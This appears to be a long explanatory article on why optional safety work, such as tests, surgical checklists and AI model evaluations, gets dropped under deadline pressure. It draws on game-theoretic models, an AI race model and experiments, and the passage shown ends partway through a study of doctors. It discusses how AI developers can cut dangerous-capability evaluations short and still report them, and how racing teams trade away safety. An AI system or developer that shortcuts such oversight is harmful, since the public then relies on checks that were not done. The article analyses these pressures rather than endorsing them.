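# Why optional safety work gets skipped under deadline pressure in software and AI development

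## What optional safety work is, in software, hospitals and AI labs

Optional safety work guards against harm, but people can skip it without stopping the job or breaking a binding rule. Programmers do it when they write tests that nobody demanded. Surgical teams do it when they read a checklist aloud in a hospital that only recommends one, and AI companies do it when they spend longer testing a new model for dangerous abilities than any law requires. This work takes time, so people are most likely to skip it when time runs short.

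### One day before release

Suppose a software team has one day left before a release and four tasks left to do. It has to finish a feature, write tests for it, get a security specialist to review it, and update the risk report, which describes what could go wrong with the product and what the company has done about it. Each task takes most of a day, and the team has enough people for one of them, perhaps two.

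If the team drops the feature, everyone knows by the next morning, because the button is missing and customers complain. The other omissions are hard to notice. Software runs the same without tests until somebody changes a related part of the program, perhaps months later, and gets no warning that the feature has stopped working. A skipped security review looks from outside like a review that found nothing. The team learns of a security hole when an attacker gets in, and if there is no hole, it never learns that it took a risk. The old risk report stays on the website, and only a reader who compares its date with the release date will notice that it is out of date.

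So the team finishes the feature. This can happen without anyone being careless or cynical. The team could also delay the release by a day, but everyone waiting for it would notice that too.

Deadline pressure is the sense that the time left is too short for everything the task demands. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that many define time pressure in nearly those words. It also describes tunneling, an idea from psychology in which people who are short of time put short-term goals above long-term ones, as when an engineer picks the quickest solution regardless of its effect on the life of the software. Time pressure can also help by keeping engineers from polishing things beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. Dropping a task is therefore not always a loss, but it becomes a shortcut when people knowingly cut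 quality or safety to meet the deadline, usually where managers cannot see it.

### The steps in each field

A unit test is a program that runs one small piece of code on a known input and checks the answer. If a function adds 20% tax to a price, the test feeds it 100 and expects 120. Developers rerun these tests after every change, and much of their value comes from the reruns. In a code review, a second developer reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. A security review is narrower. A specialist examines the feature as an attacker would, looking for ways to make it do things its developers never intended.

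In surgery the best-known step of this kind is the Surgical Safety Checklist of the World Health Organization (WHO). In the manual for it, WHO (2009) divides an operation into three phases, each with its own part of the list:

- **Sign in**, before anaesthesia. The team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure, the site and the patient's consent, and goes through allergies, breathing risks and likely blood loss.
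- **Time out**, before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, the team again confirms patient, procedure and site, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each voice their concerns. Somebody also checks that the patient has had any antibiotics needed within the past hour.
- **Sign out**, before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms the count of instruments, sponges and needles and reads the specimen labels aloud, and the team discusses recovery.

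Many of these checks were already routine around the world, according to the manual, though teams rarely did all of them. The checklist added a fixed moment for each check and a requirement to say it out loud.

AI developers have built up their own safety steps, most of them since 2023. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous abilities and behaviour before the developer deploys it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model for biological risk. Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, tried it on parts of the process of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Evaluators also have to draw out the model's full abilities, because a model that fails a poorly designed test may pass a better one.

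The developer then describes the tests, the risks and the safeguards in a system card. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for training and releasing models, and it specifies which risks call for which safeguards. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Typically the policy names a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for it and to add protections when a model comes near it. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions under which the company would halt a release.

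The risk report in the example also has a real counterpart. The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework". The policy also contains a roadmap of safety goals that the company describes as "no hard commitments", though it says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep, and its force depends largely on who checks that the company keeps it.

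### From optional to compulsory

Whether a step is optional depends less on the step than on the arrangements around it. We can rank those arrangements by what it takes to skip the step.

A purely optional safety step lapses if nobody gets round to it, so nobody has to decide to skip it. When the step is the default, it happens unless somebody decides against it. A gate is a technical or procedural block that stops work from continuing until people complete the step, and skipping the step means lifting the block or finding a way round it. A mandate is a requirement set by an employer, a platform or a law, with or without enforcement, and skipping a mandated step means breaking a rule.

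| | Software | Surgery | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optional step** | A developer asks a specialist for a security review | A team runs the checklist where professional bodies only recommend it | A company tests a model for longer than its policy demands |
| **Default** | Tests run on every change unless someone switches them off | A standing order for antibiotics applies unless the surgeon cancels it | An evaluation starts with each new version of a model unless a researcher stops it |
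| **Gate** | A change cannot join the shared code until a colleague approves it | A coordinator holds the team back until it has finished the checks | Company policy rules out release until safeguards are in place |
| **Mandate** | Card-payment rules require regular security scans | A national health authority requires the checklist for every operation | A state law requires a published report with each new model |

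The same safety step can be mandatory in some countries and optional in others. *Implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist in Switzerland* (Cullati, Licker and colleagues, 2014) notes that health authorities in France and Ireland made the WHO checklist mandatory for all surgical patients, while in other Western countries professional organisations only recommended it.

A higher place on the scale doesn't guarantee that people do the work, either. On the last evening before a deadline, a law that nobody enforces may influence a team less than a merge rule it set for itself and cannot easily bypass. Gates also differ in who enforces them. WHO wants one person, often a nurse, to coordinate the checklist and keep the team from moving to the next phase until it has dealt with every step, and warns in its manual that this person may "alienate or irritate" colleagues. A software gate works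 without anyone having to confront a colleague, though somebody usually has the rights to switch it off.

AI companies' gates are mostly promises. Under Amazon's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, if a model reaches a critical threshold and the company's measures cannot adequately reduce the risk, "we will not deploy the model" until Amazon has added safeguards that can. This has the form of a gate, but Amazon wrote the rule, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards suffice, so it holds only as long as the company wants it to. Many of the measures in such frameworks are voluntary, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes as both a possible source of adaptability and a limitation.

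The law has begun to require some of this work from AI developers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires any developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases each new model of that size. The report must include summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, and it can take the form of a system card. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026.

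Much safety work is still optional. The California law lets each developer set its own thresholds and choose its own tests, and the developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Disclosures that match or exceed the industry's best practice are "encouraged, but not required". A company can comply in full even if it plans two weeks of testing where four would be better. For the largest developers, it is therefore less certain how much safety work a report will be based on than whether they will publish one.

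### What the record shows and what people did

That question comes up in every field, and answering it takes two measures. Documented completion is the share of cases in which the record marks a step as complete, and observed completion is the share in which an observer saw people carry out the step or an instrument detected it.

Hospital records can greatly overstate how much of a safety checklist was completed. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared patients' records, in which a nurse ticks off each item, with video and sound recordings of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. The records showed that 89% of checklist items were completed, while the recordings showed 47%.

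The lower figure partly reflects how strictly the researchers measured compliance. They recorded an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so a silent check of the anaesthesia machine went down as missing. Staff also counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify. However, the checklist is meant to be spoken, and WHO expects it to be far less effective as a purely written instrument. The result also depends on what researchers count. According to both sources, the Copenhagen teams held the sign in and the time out in all 45 operations, so a study that recorded only whether those parts took place would have found perfect compliance.

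In software, the logs of an automated test system are close to direct observation because they record whether the tests ran, though not whether the tests check anything that matters. An approval on a code review is weaker evidence, because a developer can approve a change without reading it. For AI models, the public record consists mostly of documents that developers wrote about themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them verify its safety practices. This is so far only a plan, and it covers one company.

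Managers and regulators mostly see records of safety work, so their rewards and penalties affect the records first. A new rule or incentive can raise documented completion to nearly 100% while the work itself changes little. A study that relies on the same records cannot detect this and may wrongly conclude that the rule or incentive worked.

### How far the fields compare

A unit test, a sponge count and a search for dangerous abilities in an AI model are very different tasks, but they involve the same trade-off. The work immediately burdens whoever is trying to finish, while any benefit comes later, often to somebody else, and is usually an accident avoided. WHO gives the rush "to move forward with the next phase of the operation" as a reason to put one person in charge of the checks, and a software manager would recognise the problem. Evidence about why people skip such work in one field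 can therefore at least suggest hypotheses worth testing in the others.

Evidence about remedies is harder to apply from one field to another, because the checks take such different amounts of time. WHO advises that no part of the surgical checklist should take more than a minute. In Copenhagen the median was 1.8 minutes for the sign in and 0.7 for each of the other parts, in operations where the patient was in the room for a median of two hours and 41 minutes. A model evaluation takes days or weeks, and it may delay a product that a company is relying on for its year. If teams skip checks that take seconds, lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. But a reminder that gets people to do a one-minute check may not get them to do a three-week evaluation.

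The fields also differ in how often they carry out the safety step. A busy hospital runs the checklist every day, so researchers can calculate rates and compare the months before and after a change. An AI company evaluates a major new model perhaps a few times a year, and each model differs from the last. Researchers studying AI developers therefore rely largely on audits of documents and accounts of single releases. From these they can establish that a company cut a check short, but seldom what would have happened under a different rule.

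Harm is also easier to count in surgery than in AI development, because hospitals record deaths and infections. The catastrophic risks that the California Legislature had in mind involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, and nobody can run a trial with such an incident as the outcome.

Finally, a checklist has a fixed number of items (28 in the Copenhagen version), so an observer can count how many the team completed. An evaluation of an AI model has no definite end, because the evaluators could always try another method of drawing out a hidden ability. A developer under pressure therefore rarely has to skip the evaluation outright, since it can stop early and still truthfully report that it tested the model.

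## Economic and organisational models of why the work is dropped

The software team with one day left could have asked for more time instead of skipping its security review. Researchers have built several models of why people in that position often cut corners without speaking up. A developer may fear looking slow beside a colleague, an employer may reward only the work it can measure, earlier shortcuts may have created a backlog, or a rival may be about to finish first. These models lead to different predictions and, in some places, to opposite advice.

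### Fear of looking late

Developers at a manufacturing company were behind schedule on software for a new plant. They knew the plant would depend on the software and that failures would be expensive, but they took a shortcut they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School described the case, according to *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a press release from INFORMS, the society that published his research.

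Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, used game theory to work out when developers who care about quality would take shortcuts. His game has two developers and one manager. Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) describe the rules in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*. The manager gives each developer a task with a deadline, which is unrealistic with probability p. The two deadlines are independent, and each developer knows only their own. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work on time. A developer with an unrealistic one can either report a delay and do the work properly, or take a shortcut and finish on time. The manager cannot detect shortcuts.

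Three penalties determine what the developers do:

- **C** is the career penalty. Ana pays it if she reports a delay while Ben is on time, whether he had a realistic deadline or took a shortcut. If both report delays, neither looks bad and neither pays.
- **Q1** is what each developer pays if one of them takes a shortcut, because poor software harms the reputation of the company and everyone in it.
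- **Q2** is what each pays if both take shortcuts.

C is larger than Q2, and Q2 is larger than Q1.

Suppose Ana has an unrealistic deadline and expects Ben to be honest about his. If she takes a shortcut, she pays Q1 for certain. If she reports a delay, she pays C only when Ben is on time, which has probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p)C. Reporting is at least as good for her when (1 − p)C ≤ Q1, or

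p ≥ 1 − Q1/C.

Ben faces the same calculation, so at or above this threshold, neither developer can gain by being the only one to stop reporting honestly. Honest reporting is then what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

With C = 4, Q1 = 2 and Q2 = 3, the threshold is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The table shows Ana's average cost per task, before she knows whether her deadline is realistic.

| What they do when a deadline is unrealistic | Ana's expected cost | p = 0.4 | p = 0.6 |
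|---|---|---|---|
| Both report delays | p(1 − p)C | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Ana takes shortcuts, Ben reports delays | pQ1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Ana reports delays, Ben takes shortcuts | p(C + Q1) | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| Both take shortcuts | p²Q2 + 2p(1 − p)Q1 | 1.44 | 2.04 |

At p = 0.4, Ana does better by taking shortcuts whatever Ben does. Her loss is 0.80 instead of 0.96 if Ben is honest, and 1.44 instead of 2.40 if he is not. The same is true for Ben, so both take shortcuts and lose 1.44 each, when they would have lost 0.96 each by being honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would prefer a team in which everyone reported delays, but either would do worse by being the only one to report them.

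At p = 0.6, Ana loses 1.20 if she alone takes a shortcut and only 0.96 if she is honest, so two honest developers stay honest. But at every value of p, two developers who already take shortcuts also carry on, because whoever stopped would be the only one ever to miss a deadline. Austin assumes that people settle on the better outcome when both are stable, which takes a lot of trust. With these penalties and p = 0.6, Ana should report a delay only if she is at least 87% sure that Ben would do the same. At p = 0.9, she still needs to be about 64% sure. This may help explain why Basten and colleagues found that the real threshold lay above 0.5 when they tested the game in a laboratory.

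### Why extra time can backfire

Managers who worry about shortcuts often add slack by setting a deadline later than their best estimate of when the work will be done. In the game, this lowers p, the probability that a deadline is unrealistic. If p is 40% and both developers respond to unrealistic deadlines with shortcuts, slack that halves p reduces the share of tasks with shortcuts from 40% to 20%. Shortcuts would disappear only if p fell to zero.

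Slack can also increase the use of shortcuts. Suppose the probability of a delay, p, is 0.6 and both developers honestly report their delays. The manager then adds slack, which lowers p to 0.4. Anyone who reports a delay is now more likely to be the only one, so the expected career penalty for reporting rises from 1.6 to 2.4. This exceeds the penalty of 2 for a lone shortcut, so the developers switch to shortcuts, and the share of tasks with one rises from zero to 40%.

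Austin recommended setting deadlines so tight that people regularly miss them and no one stands out for missing one. Managers would keep separate, more generous estimates for planning, as INFORMS explains.

This advice depends heavily on how the manager treats delays. In the game, she compares the developers with each other. If she penalised every delay, a developer would always lose 4 by reporting one and 2 by being the only one to take a shortcut, so no value of p would make honesty the better choice. For the advice to work, a report also has to bring more time, which a team may not get if its release date is fixed. The developers also have to care about quality, because the threshold approaches 1 as Q1 approaches zero. If C is more than twice Q1 and unrealistic deadlines are rare, both developers prefer that everyone take shortcuts, since the company bears most of the harm.

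Derek Jones, who writes the software blog *The Shape of Code*, calls the analysis interesting but sees no practical use for it, because nobody has reasonable estimates of p or the penalties. Without them, a manager who follows the advice to tighten deadlines could stop just below the threshold, where shortcuts are most common. Jones also notes that code reviews would make a lone shortcut easier to detect, which weakens the assumption that the manager is unaware of shortcuts.

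Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, object that Austin left out motivation and stress. They studied projects at one information technology firm between 1984 and 1994 and found that schedule pressure had no significant effect on quality. This finding does little to settle the matter because the sample was small and they measured how far managers had cut the team's own time estimate, not how often deadlines were impossible. They also counted only defects found in testing before delivery, so they would have missed a shortcut like the one at the new plant.

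### Rewarding what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how important work can go undone even when every deadline is realistic. Its model applies when someone has several tasks and their employer can measure only some of them.

One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure, and that a fixed salary would be better. In the model, the critics are right under certain conditions. A bonus for one task increases total effort, but it also draws attention away from the others.

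The employer's problem is how large to make the bonus. Suppose it can measure feature work accurately but cannot measure testing at all. In this simple case, the best bonus for an extra hour on features is

bonus = B1 − d × B2.

B1 is the value to the employer of another hour on features, B2 is the value of another hour of testing, and d is the testing time the developer gives up for each extra hour on features. If a feature hour is worth $100, a testing hour is worth $80 and the developer gives up half an hour of testing, the best bonus is $60. If a testing hour is worth $200 instead, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth more than $200, the employer would do better to discourage feature work.

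Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a more extreme case, in which an hour of work is equally tiring whatever the task. Any bonus for one task then leads the worker to abandon the other. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage. The worker will still do some work, because the model assumes that people will work up to a point without a bonus and will divide that time as the employer asks.

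This may explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Homeowners find it hard to measure attention to detail, and a builder with a bonus for speed would have reason to neglect it. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another possible explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which makes the original completion date meaningless.

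A bonus for punctuality has the same effect in software if nobody measures testing. Unlike Austin's game, the multitask model implies that developers will test less as the reward for features grows, even if they have plenty of time. It gives no reason to expect that less realistic deadlines would help. An employer could instead measure testing, weaken the bonus, or assign features and testing to different people.

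Workers do not always respond to bonuses in this way. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Among workers with a flat base wage, output rose considerably and quality fell sharply. Workers who already earned a piece rate produced only slightly more, and their quality did not fall. Hong and colleagues consider this difference consistent with their version of the theory. In the earlier research they review, observational studies generally support the theory, but several field experiments found that rewards for quantity did not reduce quality.

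So a bonus for features could do serious damage in one company and almost none in another, depending partly on how each already pays its people. The factory experiment also measured product quality, which an inspector can check within days, so its results may not apply to safety work. MIT Sloan reports that Holmstrom has mentioned the Gulf oil spill as a case where excessive rewards for output may have led to compromises on safety, though this example illustrates the theory rather than testing it.

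### Shortcuts that create more work

A developer who drops a test today may spend next month fixing bugs it would have caught. Austin's game and the multitask model leave out this delayed effect, but it is central to the work of Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, who spent a decade studying why companies fail to keep up improvements they know are worthwhile. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and oil.

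In Repenning and Sterman's model, output depends on how many hours people work and on capability, which is how much they get done in an hour. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and improvement. When output falls short of the target, managers press people to work harder. People first give up breaks and put in overtime. Once they have no more hours to give, they cut maintenance and improvement, and output rises at once because capability takes time to decline. Later, breakdowns and defects increase, output falls further behind the target, and managers apply more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

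Suppose a software team spends 30 hours a week on features and 10 on tests and maintenance. If it drops the tests and maintenance, it has 40 hours for features, a third more than before. But each month of neglect adds two hours a week of urgent repairs. After five months the gain has disappeared, and after six the team has only 28 hours a week for features. Going back to 10 hours of tests and maintenance would then leave 18 hours for features until repairs became less frequent, which makes it hard to resume the work when the team most needs it.

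Managers can also draw the wrong conclusion from the early gain. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a manager needs six more hours of productive work a week from each person and decides that people aren't trying hard enough. Under pressure, each person finds two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager takes the six extra hours as proof that people had been slacking, and so overestimates the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three. When output falls months later, the manager is unlikely to connect the drop with the earlier pressure and applies more of it.

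Promotions can deepen the trap. People who rescue failing projects get noticed, while those who prevent failures have no visible achievement to show. One project leader told the researchers that he had risen by delivering programmes in difficult circumstances. In time the rescuers become senior managers and promote others like themselves.

The distinctive prediction is that dropping preventive work improves performance at first and worsens it later, while restoring it does the reverse. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a programme to restore preventive maintenance. Later, the average time between pump failures increased from 12 months to 58. At the chemical company Du Pont, plants that adopted a similar programme cut direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

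These comparisons are encouraging, but they cannot isolate the effect of the programme. The Du Pont plants were not assigned at random, so those that joined may have had more capable or more willing managers. BP announced partway through that it would close the Lima refinery, after which some employees left and others worked with new determination to save it. Repenning and Sterman also developed the theory, in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors*, from only one company's attempts to improve two of its processes. They later recognised the same pattern in almost every organisation they studied, but they already had it in mind, which may have made it easier to find.

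Their interviews nevertheless cast doubt on Austin's advice. He expected constant pressure to remove the stigma of being late, but engineers in these companies faced it and still hid serious problems because they feared their managers. Engineers at one company had the motto "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution", and those at another called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". In terms of Austin's game, they were stuck in the equilibrium where everyone takes shortcuts, despite a high p.

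The capability trap also requires that skipped work later create extra work for the people who skipped it. This often happens with missing tests, because the same team has to fix the bugs. It is less likely when an AI developer cuts short its search for dangerous abilities in a model. If the model has none, the developer has saved time, and if it has one, the harm may fall on people outside the organisation. The trap can explain why such a developer is always short of time, but the shortened search may not be the cause.

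### Racing a rival

Competition can lead a company to take risks even if its leaders avoid all these problems by seeing every shortcut, rewarding safety work properly and planning for the long term. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

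Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. However, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

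s = µ/(en).

With n teams and enmity e, the teams choose complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the probability drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five. It also falls as µ rises, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

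More information about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak gives up more safety to compensate. When capabilities are public, a leader with lead Δ and enmity e can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e before the second team has any reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

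More information would help Ana and Ben's manager, who cannot see their shortcuts, and the employer in the multitask model, who cannot measure testing. In the race model, however, news that a rival is close behind makes the leader less careful. This result applies to information about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues did not model what would happen if teams could verify each other's precautions, but they suggest that trust between teams would make it easier to agree on safer behaviour.

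The model also treats safety only as a cost. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that developers may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. This is a good objection where safety and usefulness overlap, since customers have little use for an AI model that ignores their instructions. It is weaker for tests of rare catastrophic abilities, because a product can sell well without being tested for them.

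Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out, among other things, uncertainty about the safety levels and differences in how hostile the teams are to one another, so its percentages are not forecasts. Adding teams can also reduce the danger in the model when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking large risks. The model also has a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies release new models several times a year and sell them alongside their rivals' products. A company that comes second can try again within months, so it has less reason to take a large risk on one release. But it is also tempted to cut testing before every release, and a small cut each time may be easier to justify than one large risk.

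## Experiments on people and AI agents under time pressure

The effect of a deadline is hard to isolate in real projects. Teams with tight deadlines often also have harder projects or less experienced staff, and either could explain why they skip tests. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving similar people the same task and varying only the time they have, or what they gain by saving it. Researchers have done this with students who played Austin's game, students who wrote tests and doctors who assessed imaginary patients. More recently, researchers have put pressure on AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

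### Austin's game with real players

Basten and colleagues tested Austin's game with students close to graduation from a software development course at a German university. The penalties were the same as in the earlier example, so in theory honest reporting could hold once p, the probability of an unrealistic deadline, reached 0.5. Students played in pairs. Each received eight points a round, minus any penalties, and exchanged the points for money at the end. After each round they learned whether their partner had delivered good or poor work, but not whether the partner's deadline had been realistic.

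In the first experiment, 48 students read about a software project and then chose between high and low quality whenever a deadline was unrealistic. They played 24 rounds with one partner and 24 with another. In the second, 124 students did small HTML programming tasks and kept the same partner for 11 rounds. Each student faced only one value of p.

The table shows how often they took shortcuts. Its last column, calculated from Basten and colleagues' counts, also includes the tasks with realistic deadlines, which needed no shortcut.

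| Experiment | p | Shortcuts as a share of unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract choices | 0.4 | 75% | 30% |
| | 0.6 | 42% | 25% |
| | 0.75 | 44% | 33% |
| | 0.9 | 21% | 19% |
| HTML tasks | 0.4 | 58% | 26% |
| | 0.5 | 45% | 24% |
| | 0.7 | 37% | 27% |
| | 0.9 | 40% | 36% |

Austin predicted a shortcut on every unrealistic deadline at p = 0.4 and on none from 0.5 upwards. In the first experiment, the share of unrealistic deadlines on which students took a shortcut did fall as p rose, but it was still above 40% at p = 0.75. Both partners usually chose high quality only at p = 0.9, where they did so about 60% of the time in the first 24 rounds and almost always in the next 24. In the HTML experiment, the shortcut rate fell from 58% to 37% and then rose slightly.

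The evidence for a trend is also weaker than it might seem from the number of decisions. Each student made many decisions and reacted to a partner, so hundreds of decisions came from only a few dozen independent pairs. When Basten and colleagues treated each pair as one observation, they found a fairly clear trend with the second set of partners in the first experiment. In the HTML experiment, the trend was not statistically significant. If p made no difference, a trend at least that strong would still appear about 17% of the time.

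The last column shows a further reason for managers to be cautious. Raising p makes people more honest about each unrealistic deadline, but it also creates more unrealistic deadlines. In the HTML experiment, students took shortcuts on 36% of all their tasks at p = 0.9, compared with 26% at p = 0.4. If the aim is fewer shortcuts in the finished product, the second experiment does not support Austin's advice to tighten deadlines. The first supports it only at p = 0.9, which Basten and colleagues say "might be unworkable".

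The results also depend on the penalties. In a trial session before the main experiments, milder penalties put the theoretical threshold at two thirds, but the players did not settle on honest reporting even at p = 0.9. Basten and colleagues then chose penalties that lowered the threshold. They suggest that risk aversion may raise the real threshold.

Conversely, many students were honest when the theory predicted they would not be. At p = 0.4, they reported a delay on 25% of unrealistic deadlines in the first experiment and on 43% in the second. One likely reason is that they met the same partner again. Several students in the first experiment said they had deliberately changed their behaviour in the last round because the partner could no longer take revenge. Colleagues also work together repeatedly, so fear of retaliation could keep some of them honest too, although it is harder to punish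 a shortcut that nobody can see.

Experiments with pairs of students playing for small sums can show whether people understand these incentives and respond in the expected direction, but not how strongly a developer would respond. The career penalty of four points was worth 20 cents in the first experiment and 67 cents in the second. The harm from poor quality was also just a deduction from the players' earnings, and no customer used the software. Basten and colleagues add that the game fits less well where developers talk every day, because colleagues then tend to know whose deadline was impossible.

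### Writing tests against the clock

Austin's players could only do a task properly or badly. In practice people can also work faster, and if the quality of their work doesn't suffer, a tight deadline might not threaten safety work at all. Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues examined this in *Time Pressure* (2014) with 54 software engineering students in Finland. The students read a requirements specification, a document that describes what a program should do. They then had two equally important tasks, which were to outline tests for the program and to list defects in the document, such as a missing requirement for what a cash machine should do when it runs out of money.

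Each student could take part in two sessions, one with time pressure and one without, using a different specification each time. In the session with time pressure, the researchers multiplied the student's performance points by a factor that shrank every minute, from 1.8 after five minutes to 1 after 45 and 0.2 after 85. Neither session had a fixed deadline, because some students might have met one easily while others had no chance. The shrinking factor put similar pressure on fast and slow workers.

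| Average result | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Test score | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Test score per hour | 32.5 | 22.7 |

Students under time pressure found about 37% more defects and earned 43% more test points per hour, while their totals hardly changed. They felt more rushed but were just as motivated and not significantly more frustrated. Mäntylä and colleagues conclude that moderate pressure for a limited time can make simple, well-structured work more efficient.

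The small drop in defects found was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out anything from a slight improvement to a moderate decline. Work experience may also matter. Students who had worked in the software industry found more defects under pressure (4.8 on average, against 4.2 without it), while the other students found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). This contrast fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also counted defects without weighing their severity, so a student who missed a dangerous omission but noted two trivial ones would have scored higher than a student who found only the dangerous one.

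The reward scheme matters even more for optional work. A student who skipped the tests would have had no test score to multiply, so students gained from speed only if they wrote the tests. The experiment therefore shows that people can write tests faster when testing is the assigned task, but not whether they would write tests at all when they are rewarded for something else, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

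Other experiments found greater drawbacks to working quickly. In *More testers* (2013), Mäntylä and Itkonen studied people who tested software by hand. Those under time pressure found 71% more defects per hour but fewer in total, although the comparison is less reliable because the groups worked in somewhat different conditions. *Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* (Salman and Turhan, 2018) reports two experiments with 87 graduate students, each of whom tested software either with or without time pressure. The researchers measured coverage, the percentage of the correct test cases that a student identified, rather than output per hour.

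Time pressure significantly affected the students' coverage but not how well they thought they had done. Salman and Turhan conclude that the testers overestimated themselves. When the researchers controlled for time pressure and session, students with lower coverage also tended to rate their performance higher. This is a problem for any team that relies on its members to say when testing is sufficient, because testers who don't realize that a deadline has left gaps can't warn the others.

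The total number of tests also doesn't show which kinds are missing. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues describe how testers tend to write relatively more tests that agree with the specification than tests that go against it. For a login page, testers might check that the right password works but not what happens when someone enters ten thousand characters. Security depends heavily on the second kind of test, so a team could write as many tests as usual and still lose much of its protection.

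### What doctors leave out

An experiment on doctors shows in more detail which steps people drop. In *The influence of time pressure on adherence to guidelines in primary care*, Tsiga, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2013) gave 34 general practitioners in Thessaloniki, Greece, written cases of patients with viral respiratory infections. Each doctor worked through two cases without a time limit and two against a countdown clock, in varying order. The clock allowed the average time doctors had needed for each question in a pilot study, minus one standard deviation (a measure of how much those times varied). When the time ran out, the screen moved on. Two experts compared the answers with Greek national guidelines.

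| Share of cases in which the doctor would | No time limit | Countdown clock |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to the lungs | 94% | 99% |
| Inspect the throat | 90% | 85% |
| Examine the nervous system | 82% | 41% |
| Ask about disturbed consciousness | 13% | 1% |
| Advise the patient not to smoke | 13% | 0% |
| Diagnose a viral infection | 99% | 99% |

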